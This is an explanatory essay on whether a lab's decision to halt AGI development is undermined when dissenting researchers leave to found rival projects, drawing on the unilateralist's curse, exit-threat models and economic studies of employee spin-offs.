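# When researchers who oppose a decision to stop leave to found their own AGI projects

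## Why a decision to stop does not bind the people who disagree with it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers, including some at those companies, think the attempt could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A project might therefore decide to stop before it reaches AGI, but that decision would bind its researchers only while they worked there.

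Suppose a laboratory of 200 people is training a series of increasingly capable models. The latest one behaves in tests in ways that alarm most of the staff, and the laboratory votes to halt the programme. Six members think the tests prove very little. They resign, find investors, and within a year are training the next model in the series at another company. Because of the vote, the laboratory's computers are idle, its code stays on its own servers, and the other 194 people have stopped the work. But the vote has not achieved the majority's aim of preventing the next model, because the six who left are building it.

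A stop is a project's decision to halt work on more capable AI, permanently or temporarily, because of the danger. A laboratory that halts a training run because it has run out of money has not made a stop. A split occurs when members who disagree with a project's decision leave and continue the work elsewhere. If the six had resigned in protest and become teachers, that would not have been a split. Their company is a spin-off, a new organisation founded by former employees of another in the same field. Spin-offs are common in many industries, and most have nothing to do with a stop.

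### What the six take with them

The most obvious thing for departing researchers to take is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. RAND, an American research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work and warns that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay on security in AI research, recounts two leaks. In January 2024 a large model leaked from the French company Mistral, apparently through an employee of another firm with which Mistral had shared it. Meta had planned to release its LLaMA model gradually, to researchers and partners, but somebody posted it on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. Neither leak involved researchers leaving to found their own project, so the two cases show only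 how easily a finished model can spread once one person with access decides to pass it on.

Even if the six steal nothing, they leave with algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train a more capable model with a given amount of computing power. They might remember, for example, that a certain kind of data helps most near the end of training, or that a promising method fails above a certain size. Each of these findings fits in one sentence but may have taken the laboratory months of experiments. Knowing what failed is nearly as valuable as knowing what worked, since a new team can skip the failures.

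Researchers who leave also take tacit knowledge with them, which is skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. An experienced engineer may sense in the first hours of a training run that it is going wrong, and know which of many possible faults to look at first. A thief could not get this skill by copying the laboratory's files, but the laboratory cannot keep it when the engineer resigns, so a departure can transfer knowledge that a theft could not.

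Last, the six know that the method works at large scale. A team that has never seen it work has to gamble that it will, and persuade investors to do the same. Even if the six forgot every technical detail, they would still know that a working method exists and roughly where to look for it. People who never worked at the laboratory can learn some of this too, because once a halt on grounds of danger becomes public, every competitor knows that something powerful was within reach.

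Deleting the weights would take care of the file and leave the other three where they were.

### Closure, and the gap in it

Much of the vocabulary for keeping such things inside a project comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. It stayed private until 30 May 2022, when his colleague Rob Bensinger posted it on the discussion site LessWrong. Bensinger explained under the post that MIRI staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a rewrite they were happy with, and that MIRI had since become more willing to share its thinking.

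The document names six requirements: trustworthy command, research closure, security against spies and thieves, a commitment to the common good, people who understand how hard it is to make an AGI safe, and enough resources to stay a year or more ahead of less careful rivals. Closure means that a project can confine its code, methods and lessons to a trustworthy section of itself and prevent their "release by sheer default", as Yudkowsky puts it. The default he had in mind was publication, which is how machine learning researchers ordinarily make their names.

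He grades closure on three levels. At the "token" level, everybody accepts that some colleagues want to keep some things secret. Nobody has to publish a discovery that would plainly speed up AI, but somebody always objects that another group will publish it in six months anyway, and holding back requires a moderate personal sacrifice. At the "improving" level, some of the staff understand why secrecy matters and form a closed group within the project, with the leadership's approval. At the "adequate" level, everyone on the project understands and agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it. This is the highest level for closure, while the scale for security continues up to military grade.

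The strictness follows from the scenario Yudkowsky thought most likely. He expected that for at least a year, the leading project would have an AGI that it could not yet safely use for the one task that mattered, preventing anyone else from destroying the world with a similar system. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He also expected that if the main ideas and design lessons leaked, others could build an uncontrollable AGI sooner and with 10% as much labour.

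That last estimate is the part of the document most relevant to the six, because researchers who leave honestly still take ideas and lessons with them. It is a guess, and Yudkowsky offers no calculation or precedent for it. It also seems to compare a safe system with an unsafe one, so some of the saving would come from leaving out the safety work and would exist even if nothing had leaked. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much a team gains from the ideas alone.

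The document foresees that people within a project may disagree over what to do with an AGI, but it expects the conflict to come from the project's leadership. Under trustworthy command, Yudkowsky wants a board that will not object if the technical leaders keep the means to erase the disks, in case the board suddenly tries to give the AI away to the public. Erasing the disks offers some protection against the board, but it does not prevent engineers who remember what was on them from using that knowledge in a project of their own.

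Adequate closure has a related weakness. It depends on everyone's agreement, and a split begins when that agreement ends. The staff have also agreed to secrecy, which is different from agreeing to stop. The six may believe in secrecy as firmly as anyone and still use all of the laboratory's secrets in their own training runs. They would probably guard those secrets well, because their new company would have a lead to protect. Dividing information among separate groups helps somewhat, because each leaver knows only a part. It helps least with senior researchers, who need to know how the parts fit together.

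A commenter who signs as Ofer made the essential point under the 2022 post, apparently in the months after it was published. Ofer wrote that even with adequate closure and excellent security, there is still a risk of researchers "quitting and then joining a competing effort or starting their own AGI company", with the benefit of what they have learned. The comment does not mention a stop and covers anyone who leaves, for any reason. None of the sixty-odd other comments takes up the point, though many are part of long exchanges about how to make an AGI safe.

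A year later, Raemon (2023) made the link to a stop in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*. The paper examined a plan then popular in AI companies, which was to use weak AI systems to learn how to control somewhat stronger ones, repeat this step by step, and pause if the next step looked too dangerous. Raemon asked whether an organisation could carry out the pause, while most of the debate had been about whether the technical part could work. Raemon listed several obstacles. It is hard to notice when to pause. Managers do not know what to give idle staff to do, and staff who fear for their jobs push against the pause before it begins. People who disagree with a pause "can just quit the company and work elsewhere", so a laboratory could proceed carefully while its former employees did something reckless.

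Raemon proposes winning people over beforehand, so that everyone with any power in the project, including the engineers who could take insights to another company, regards readiness to stop as one of their main duties. Raemon argues from experience as a manager and from comparisons with hospitals and biological laboratories, and cites no AI company that paused and lost its staff in this way. Still, of the three texts, Raemon's description of the risk is the closest to the invented case. It leaves out only the founding of a new company, which Ofer's sentence includes.

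### Four kinds of departure

Some people leave AI projects because they think the project is too cautious, and others because they think it is not cautious enough. Steven Adler, who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, was in the second group. Fortune (2025) reported that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI, because even a laboratory that wanted to build AGI responsibly would face others who cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster.

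Researchers on either side of a decision to stop may leave to join a rival or found something new. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and presented it as a company that would put safety first. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* asked whether it was becoming a disturbing pattern for unhappy engineers to leave an AI organisation and start another that claims to be safer. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, is the best-known earlier example.

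| | Joins a rival | Founds a new project |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the project too cautious | The researcher in Raemon's post who quits for a laboratory with fewer restrictions | The six in the invented case |
| Thinks the project not cautious enough | A researcher who moves to a competitor with stricter safety rules | Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence |

The top-right cell contains the feared case, in which people who think a stop was a mistake found a project to undo it. The table omits people who give up frontier work altogether. Its rows are also less certain than they look, because they are based on what leavers say about their motives, and members of a founding team may disagree. Another commenter on the Sutskever post found Gross's views on AI safety "at best unclear" and wanted both co-founders to state theirs.

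The remaining cells matter because knowledge spreads whatever the motive of the person who carries it. If a researcher leaves out of fear and founds a careful company that trains frontier models, two groups have the knowledge instead of one, and a later stop would need the consent of both. Yudkowsky observes that when a tightly closed project merges with a looser one, the result is only as closed as the looser one. The same should hold, on a smaller scale, when one member of the tight project takes a job at the loose one. Yet he also wrote that, with a great deal of money, he would try to start a serious project in a separate organisation with the OpenAI researchers who could pass a screening. That plan belongs at the bottom right of the table. It relies on a few people being able to leave with enough knowledge to begin again, which is also what makes the top right worrying.

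### Two claims to test

The fear about the six combines a claim about people with a claim about knowledge, and either could be true without the other.

The claim that a stop makes a split likely holds only if those who disagree prefer leaving to staying and arguing, enough of them leave at about the same time, and somebody pays for their computers. One theoretical reason to expect a split is the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to be done too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone. Staff may also get their way without leaving, through the exit threat, which is the influence they have over a decision because they could leave. In that case the work never stops, so they have no reason to split off.

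The claim that the leavers' knowledge stays dangerous depends on how soon outsiders would have found the same things, how quickly the field moves past them, and how far a small team can get without the old laboratory's machines. It also depends on whether the laboratory was right to be alarmed, since the six may have read the tests correctly, in which case their company is no worse than any other.

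Very little evidence bears on both claims at once. If a researcher leaves a company that never stopped and builds a strong model elsewhere, that is some evidence about how well people can carry knowledge to a new project, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a stop.

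## The theoretical argument that a stop leads to a split

In a large enough laboratory, somebody will probably think the danger is exaggerated. If a few such people can leave and find backing, the halted work will continue under those who fear it least. Managers who foresee this may never order a stop. The probability theory behind this argument is sound, so most of the doubt concerns its assumptions about how people behave.

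### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a story about vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The majority's good judgement made no difference because one person was enough to release the information.

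Their model of such cases has N people, each considering an initiative whose true value to the world is V*, which is negative if the initiative is harmful. Nobody knows V*. Each person forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, any one person wrongly approves with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that at least one of the N does so is

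P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, a person acting alone goes ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the harmful initiative happens 58% of the time. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case, nobody makes a large enough mistake to go ahead, and the probability stays at zero, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper.

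Everyone in the model means well, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The bias appears because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, under which a larger group's majority vote is more likely to be correct if each voter is more often right than wrong and they err independently. Both results can hold for the same group, so a laboratory may be almost certain to vote the right way and also almost certain to include someone who disagrees.

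The model only partly fits a laboratory that has just decided to stop. Bostrom and colleagues assume that people err independently, care only about the common good, and can each carry out the initiative alone, and that its value is the same whoever does it. But the six in the invented case read the same test results as everyone else and may own shares in the company. They cannot train a frontier model without investors, and they may believe that they would do it more safely than a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and warns of "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". The model suits rival companies better than colleagues, since each company already has its own computers, and a split adds another rival company.

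### Twenty people or two hundred

If a laboratory's work is dangerous and each of its 20 members independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one member makes that mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The chance that eleven or more make it, enough to win a majority vote to continue, is below one in a billion.

One dissenter is not enough to form a company. If a new project needs three, the chance that the laboratory of 20 has enough is about 7.5%, which is what remains after subtracting the chances of none (35.85%), exactly one (37.74%) and exactly two (18.87%). For a laboratory of 200, the chance is about 99.8%. That laboratory would have ten dissenters on average, and the chance of at least six, the number in the invented case, is 94%.

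The increase from 7.5% to 99.8% comes entirely from staff size. A larger staff has more dissenters, but a new project still needs the same number of people. So the argument is much stronger for a company with hundreds of researchers than for a small group.

The 5% is invented, and surveys of the field suggest that real disagreement could be wider. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of whether countries would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence, cites data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51.4% of them saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as the permanent loss of human control, so about half or more put the chance lower. These figures give no reason to think that 5% is too high, but they don't directly measure opposition to a stop. A researcher who puts the danger at 8% might still favour one, and people who have just watched their own model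 behave alarmingly have evidence that the field at large lacks.

### Shared evidence, money and computers

Colleagues read the same reports and listen to the same senior people, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The table compares three cases in which each member has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the work safe.

| How members come to misjudge | At least 1 of 20 | At least 3 of 20 | At least 3 of 200 |
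|---|---|---|---|
| Each errs independently | 64% | 7.5% | 99.8% |
| Half the time the evidence is clear (1% err), half the time murky (9% err) | 52% | 13% | 66% |
| All trust one report, which misleads 5% of the time | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, a lone dissenter becomes less likely in the small laboratory, but a group of three becomes more likely because the mistakes now come in clusters. In the large laboratory, the risk falls by a third because, when the evidence is clear, only about two of the 200 researchers misread it, which is often too few to found a project.

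The bottom row contains no splits, because either nobody is misled and everyone accepts the stop, or everyone is misled and no stop takes place. A split requires evidence that persuades most of the staff but not all of them.

A more obvious danger also produces fewer dissenters. If errors follow a bell curve, as in the original model, and the harm is three times their standard deviation, the chance that three of 200 people judge the work safe is about 0.3%. The danger of AGI is not this obvious, because a stop comes before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The staff have to judge a system that nobody has built from the behaviour of a weaker one.

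Many people who think a stop is a mistake will stay anyway, because they like their colleagues, have children at school nearby, or expect the stop to be short. If only one dissenter in five is willing to resign, each member has a 1% chance of leaving. The chance of finding at least three leavers among 200 members then drops from 99.8% to 32%, and among 20 members it is about 0.1%. If the three then have an even chance of raising the money, the chance that the large laboratory produces a funded rival is 16%.

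Even odds may be too low, because the unilateralist's curse applies to investors as well. The most optimistic investor can fund the project even if all the others refuse. If the founders approach ten investors, each with an independent 20% chance of agreeing, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one. The true figure would be different because investors copy each other. Access to computing power is a better barrier than funding where only a few companies can supply enough of it, since a small group is less likely to include someone willing to take the risk.

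### What the dissenters ought to do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to do this.

People can resolve some disagreements by sharing their data and reasoning, but the paper concedes that they often still disagree afterward. In the invented laboratory, the staff saw the tests and argued before they voted, and they still disagreed.

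People can also allow for the chance that they are too optimistic. The winner of an auction is the bidder who valued the item most highly, and has probably overvalued it, so a sensible bidder offers less than the item seems to be worth. Somebody considering a risky initiative should likewise ask what it would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when the true values of initiatives are spread around zero and people's errors in estimating them are spread just as widely. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, while each of two people should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four should wait for 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues, against a common misreading, that the curse does not affect groups of agents as such, because agents who know they are fallible act more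 cautiously.

The six dissenters have more information than people in the model, because they know how the vote went. If all 200 members were independent judges, each right 95% of the time, a count of 194 to 6 would multiply the odds that the work is dangerous by 19^188, a number with 241 digits. People who lose a vote don't reason this way, which is defensible if the 194 all relied on one report or followed one admired colleague, because their votes then amount to little more than a single judgement. Shared evidence therefore reduces the number of dissenters in a large laboratory, but it also gives the remaining dissenters a reason to discount the majority.

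The last approach is to defer to the group when acting, even if one privately disagrees. Members could obey existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote and abide by it, or, if no vote is possible, imagine one. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though it wouldn't correct that person's mistakes. In the simulations that Bostrom and colleagues ran for five people, a majority vote did nearly as well as perfect knowledge. As a real case of deference, they cite a large group of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

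The microbiologists' agreement extended well beyond one employer, whereas the vote in the hypothetical laboratory covers only its own staff. The vote also works only if the losers abide by it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in an example where five countries could each alter the climate. Four promise to respect a vote, while the fifth wants to take part but will alter the climate whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be fair to exclude the fifth. A laboratory could hardly do the same, because its managers don't know in advance who would leave after losing, and a researcher without a vote can still resign.

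### Who would run the new company

The model can also be used to estimate how unusual the leavers would be. If errors again follow a bell curve and each person has a 5% chance of judging the dangerous work safe, the average estimate across the whole laboratory is correct, but those who judge the work safe underrate the danger by an average of about two standard deviations. If they all leave, the new company consists entirely of people who underrated the danger, while the average estimate among the remaining staff becomes more cautious by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

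Whether that company behaves less cautiously depends on why its founders were wrong. Some may have misread one set of tests. Their next judgement would be about as good as anybody's, so they might stop at the next warning. Others may be optimists by temperament, or may hold a theory on which the usual warning signs mean little, and they would probably underrate the next warning too. The model treats errors as random, so it does not separate these two kinds of founder. People who gave up their jobs over the disagreement seem more likely to be the second kind. Even the first kind would no longer have the colleagues who outvoted them last time, and would have told investors that the work could go on.

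Researchers' views affect who works at a laboratory long before it votes on whether to stop. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judge an initiative harmful may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who have that ability leaves them out. Researchers who think AGI is too dangerous to build may never join a laboratory that is building it, or may leave early. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers tended to move to Anthropic. Such moves leave fewer people at the old company who would vote to stop.

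A researcher can oppose a stop without thinking AI is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AGI, each of whom would suffer if either caused a disaster. When one rival trusts its own safety work more than the other's, a greater fear of disaster makes it more willing to move first, even if its own safety work is inadequate. A researcher who fears disaster could leave a stopped laboratory for the same reason, to build AGI before someone they trust less does. A person can also fear AI and distrust pauses. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* was written by someone who had favoured a pause but became more wary of one after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs, at a time when a string of incidents had made a pause seem likely.

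The researchers who leave would all rather continue their own work than have everyone stop, but some may prefer this because they fear what others will build. The claim that the least worried leave is therefore too simple. Those who leave out of fear might run a careful company in most respects, but they would still have gone ahead on evidence that persuaded most of their colleagues to stop.

### The threat to leave

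All of this assumes that the managers call the stop and then see who resigns. If they think ahead, they might not call it.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that discontented members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Loyalty makes some of them stay and argue when they could leave. Exit can weaken voice, because people who leave no longer press for change from inside. If a laboratory stops its AGI work and dissenters can leave easily, the stop may hold there while the work resumes elsewhere. Dissenters who cannot leave easily remain at the laboratory, where they have a strong reason to try to get the decision reversed.

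The option of exit can also strengthen voice. In 2017 the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned Hirschman's scheme into a formal game between a government and a citizen. The government gives way if it needs the citizen to stay more than it needs whatever it wanted to take, and if the citizen would lose less by leaving than by giving it up. The citizen doesn't have to threaten to leave. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, whose ability to move its capital abroad kept taxes on invested capital low even under Social Democratic governments.

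*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post from after November 2023, applies the same logic to AI companies. The post repeats Raemon's concern about idle staff and lost jobs. A pause would most affect the people who train the frontier models. They tend to have high status and long service, so they can rally the rest of the staff, and their knowledge would help any competitor that hired them. A company that expects to lose them has a strong incentive never to pause, and if it pauses anyway, it loses people to companies that don't.

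The writer admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how AI companies govern themselves, so the post reasons from incentives rather than inside knowledge. Its one example is the revolt of OpenAI's staff when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The post is mainly about people joining existing rivals, but whether they join a rival or found their own project matters little to the force of a threat to leave, since the company loses them either way.

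The threat to leave carries more weight when staff have good alternatives. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired the engineer Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. Few engineers get such offers, but those who do are the ones a company would least like to lose, and they may give up nothing by leaving.

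Pay in shares makes matters worse, as a commenter under the *Employee Incentives* post observed. A company that stops developing more capable models will probably earn less, which would lower the value of its shares. Shares that employees already own lose value whether they stay or leave, so they give staff a reason to oppose a stop beforehand but no reason to resign afterwards. Shares that employees will receive only if they stay normally discourage them from leaving, but a fall in the share price weakens that incentive and makes them cheaper to hire away. Consider an engineer who will receive $6 million in shares over the next three years. A rival offering the same salary would have to add more than $6 million to hire this engineer. If a stop cuts the share price by two-thirds, a little over $2 million would be enough.

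*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes that a responsible laboratory tell every new employee on arrival that it plans to pause and that their equity "might tank". A commenter there adds the condition that capabilities staff must not "leave for a capabilities startup" during the pause. That condition would require a laboratory to prevent the split in the invented case. Another commenter doubts that a frontier laboratory could turn smoothly to safety research, because by the time of a pause it would have a culture of building ever larger models, and deals in place that would make its people rich if they carried on.

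AI itself may change these calculations. One commenter under the *Employee Incentives* post expects AI systems that improve AI to let companies replace talented people with computing power. Threats to resign would then be less effective, but a new project would also need fewer founders. If one founder were enough instead of three, the chance of finding enough founders among 20 independent colleagues would rise from 7.5% to 64%, provided that one person could get the computers.

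The threat of staff leaving makes the historical record hard to interpret. Managers have the most reason to avoid a stop when many of their staff would leave over it, and without a stop there can be no split. The stops that do happen will tend to be at laboratories where few people object, or where the danger is unusually clear. A shortage of documented splits after a stop could therefore mean that fear of a split prevents stops, that stops rarely lead to splits, or that laboratories have seldom seen a reason to stop.

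### If the dissenters are right

The arithmetic assumes that the work was dangerous. If the work was safe, stopping was the mistake, and the six who left corrected it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends the general record of people who act without society's consent and criticizes the habit of invoking the curse to restrain them.

Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. In the working paper they also admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call "embarrassing". They reply that successful rebels may be better remembered than failed ones. They also suggest that people in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so an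 excess of unilateral action did some good by offsetting that deference. The second reply offers little support to the founders of AI companies, because their industry does not suffer from too much deference. Science now rewards originality, as the paper points out, and the AI industry offers its engineers fortunes to start again elsewhere.

The jury theorem can help us decide when to believe the dissenters. If the staff judged independently and each was usually right, a large majority for a stop would almost never be wrong. A mistaken stop is plausible mainly when everyone relied on the same faulty evidence. In that case, the six dissenters would need to say what was wrong with the tests, and a better test might settle the disagreement without anyone resigning.

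Being probably right would not by itself justify going ahead. Say there is a 90% chance that the six are right that the next model is safe, that building it now instead of later would bring a benefit of 1, and that a catastrophe would do harm of 100. The expected value of going ahead is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100, or −9.1. A mistaken stop can end when better evidence arrives, while a catastrophe may be permanent. But the result depends on the numbers. If many people would die because a delay made cures arrive late, or if the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand, the same calculation favours the six. Much of the dispute over a stop would be about these quantities, which counting votes does not determine.

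### If others are already racing

Another reply on behalf of the six, that their company would change nothing because the world already has several like it, is overstated. If five companies are trying to build AGI and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41%. A sixth company raises it to 47%, adding six percentage points instead of the ten it would add if there were no others.

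By the same reasoning, the stop was worth less. If the new company adds only six points because others are racing, then the old laboratory's halt removed only six. It is inconsistent to claim that the stop mattered a great deal but that resuming the work elsewhere hardly matters, unless the new company is much weaker than the old laboratory.

A project founded by researchers who leave after a stop may be weaker because it has less money and fewer people. But if the laboratory that stopped was ahead of the rest and the leavers carry its lead with them, the project may matter more than a new competitor usually would. This depends on whether a lead can last. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which a few researchers doubted that laboratories could keep an advantage to themselves, citing staff changing jobs, espionage and other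 groups making the same discoveries.

### Stopping too readily

The curse can also work in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one member of a group can block an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will act too rarely. One of their examples is the veto held by each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council. If any one of 20 people at a laboratory could halt a training run, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe run dangerous, the laboratory would halt 64% of its safe runs. A majority vote does not have this bias. The case for the six is therefore stronger if a single nervous executive called the stop than if 194 colleagues voted for it.

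A laboratory's founders may still want such a veto, which lets anyone stop the work, because a needless halt would harm them less than a catastrophe. But the veto covers only the laboratory's own computers. If one pessimist uses it to close the project, a few optimists with money can restart the work under another name. Because they can leave, the optimists have the final decision even where the internal rules favour caution, as long as they can obtain the computers.

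## Statistical studies of employees who leave to found rival firms

Economists have for decades studied departures like that of the six, in industries where people argued about products and profits. In many innovative industries, at least a fifth of new firms are spin-offs, which tend to outlive other start-ups. Their histories bear only on how a disagreement leads to a resignation and how much of the old firm's ability leaves with the people, because their founders were not resisting a halt on grounds of danger.

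### When disagreement exceeds the cost of leaving

The best-known model of such departures comes from Klepper and Thompson's *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, a 2009 working paper published in a journal in 2010. In the model, a firm chooses a strategy, represented by a number x, but nobody knows the best value, θ. The firm is worth A − (θ − x)², where A is its value when x equals θ.

Each manager receives private evidence about θ in every period and tells the others what it suggests. The firm adopts an average of the managers' views, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager who thinks the firm's setting is wrong by Δ expects the mistake to cost Δ². The manager leaves once Δ² reaches k, the cost of founding a firm.

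Suppose an engineer thinks the best setting is 4, everyone else thinks it is 0, and starting a new firm costs 10. If the engineer has 40% of the influence, the firm chooses 1.6, which is 2.4 away from the engineer's preferred setting. The square of that gap is 5.76, less than the cost of a new firm, so the engineer stays. If a new chief executive cuts the engineer's influence to 10%, the firm chooses 0.4, the squared gap rises to 12.96, and the engineer resigns.

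People who share their evidence honestly and agree on how reliable it is should end up agreeing on what the firm should do. To let disagreement persist, Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information than the rest and that the others cannot recognise this. The other managers give the expert's evidence no more weight than their own, while the expert gives it more. In this model, a firm never produces a spin-off if it has no such expert or if the expert makes all the decisions.

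In the model of the unilateralist's curse, those who go ahead are the ones with the largest errors, whereas Klepper and Thompson's leavers know more than the colleagues who overruled them. The commercial success of spin-offs fits Klepper and Thompson's account better, but it reflects judgement about products. An engineer may be right that a smaller laser will sell without having any special insight into whether an AI system is safe.

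Klepper and Thompson use the model to explain five patterns in earlier studies:

- In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, the rate of spin-offs rises until a firm is about 14 years old and then falls. Disagreement takes time to build up, and later the managers learn enough to converge.
- Spin-offs become more common around a takeover or a change of chief executive, which often reduces the influence of existing managers.
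- Better firms produce more spin-offs, because the unrecognised expert improves the firm before leaving it.
- Better firms also tend to produce better spin-offs, since the same expert contributes to both.
- Spin-offs do better than other new firms because their founders start with what they learned at the old one.

This is weaker support than five successful predictions would be, because Klepper and Thompson already knew the patterns when they built the model. They also concede that the superior performance of spin-offs is "virtually built into" the model. A simpler explanation for some of the patterns is that people learn more at good firms. In *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) had already tested a disagreement theory on every company that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966, and used it to explain why the industry gathered around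 Detroit.

A stop would be an extreme case of the model. Ordinary managers can settle on a compromise product, but a laboratory that halts its work sets the dial to 0, however much influence the dissenters had before. In the example, the squared gap becomes 16, well above the cost of 10. Slowing the work would leave a smaller gap and might keep the engineer from leaving. The pattern in firms' ages is also some reason for concern, since OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (2021) are both younger than 14 years.

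### Projects that the parent firm turned down

Klepper and Thompson also collected short histories of 30 prominent spin-offs: nine car makers, thirteen Silicon Valley semiconductor firms and eight laser firms. In about half of them, the founders left to pursue a product or technique that the parent had rejected, neglected or dropped. Most of the others followed quarrels over management, pay, patents or a takeover. These are leading or representative firms, not a random sample, so the proportion can't be generalized to all spin-offs.

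A rejected proposal is only loosely similar to a decision to stop. Cases in which the parent firm began the work and then gave it up are closer.

| Parent | Work it gave up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | A small car begun at Buick, which bankers dropped after taking control | William Durant, whom they had ousted, developed it at Chevrolet (1911) |
| Coherent | A ceramic tube for its ion laser, which proved hard to manufacture | An engineer whose solution the firm had ignored left with two colleagues and founded Lexel (1974) |
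| Xerox | Helium-cadmium lasers, after an internal dispute | Technical staff left and continued to make them at Omnichrome (1982) |

Omnichrome is the case closest to the hypothetical laboratory. Xerox ended a line of work on lasers, and some of the people doing it disagreed and continued it at Omnichrome. However, nobody at Xerox seems to have thought the lasers were dangerous, and a company that gives up a product has little reason to mind if someone else makes it.

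Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, point out that history is "replete with examples" of spin-offs that continued what their parents were abandoning, although most models assume that founders want to try something new. In their model, a team that uses one technology considers switching to another of unknown value, and members who disagree strongly enough may leave to pursue either one. Researchers who oppose a decision to stop would correspond to the members who prefer the old technology. The theory shows that ordinary differences of belief can cause such a split, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

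*Jewels in the crown*, a study of founders' motives and how they assemble their teams, observes that nearly all theories describe founders as exploiting projects from their old firm, but that the evidence does not always fit this. If many founders leave for other reasons and choose a product afterwards, an employer that keeps a disputed project alive could prevent fewer departures than those theories imply.

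### What disk-drive founders brought with them

The most detailed evidence on inherited knowledge comes from makers of computer disk drives, whose products changed so fast that researchers could follow each firm's technical standing from year to year. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) used a trade publication that had tracked the industry since 1977. Of the 153 firms that entered the industry between 1977 and 1997, 40 were spin-offs. The spin-offs had an average of 2.47 founders, all senior employees, and 72% of the founders came from research, engineering or production. In a given year, about one in 25 existing firms produced a spin-off.

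Agarwal and colleagues measured a firm's technical know-how by dividing the amount of data its best drive stored per square inch by the figure for the best drive of the same diameter on the market that year. They averaged this ratio over all the sizes the firm made, so a firm at the frontier in every size scored 1. They also measured what they called market pioneering, which was how often a firm brought out a new size of drive within a year of that size first appearing in the industry.

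Only four of the 40 spin-offs began with a lower technical score than their parent. Among spin-offs whose parents were market pioneers, 33% became pioneers themselves, compared with 6.8% of the rest. Spin-offs were more likely to survive than any other kind of entrant, including established firms from other industries and ventures that disk-drive companies had backed.

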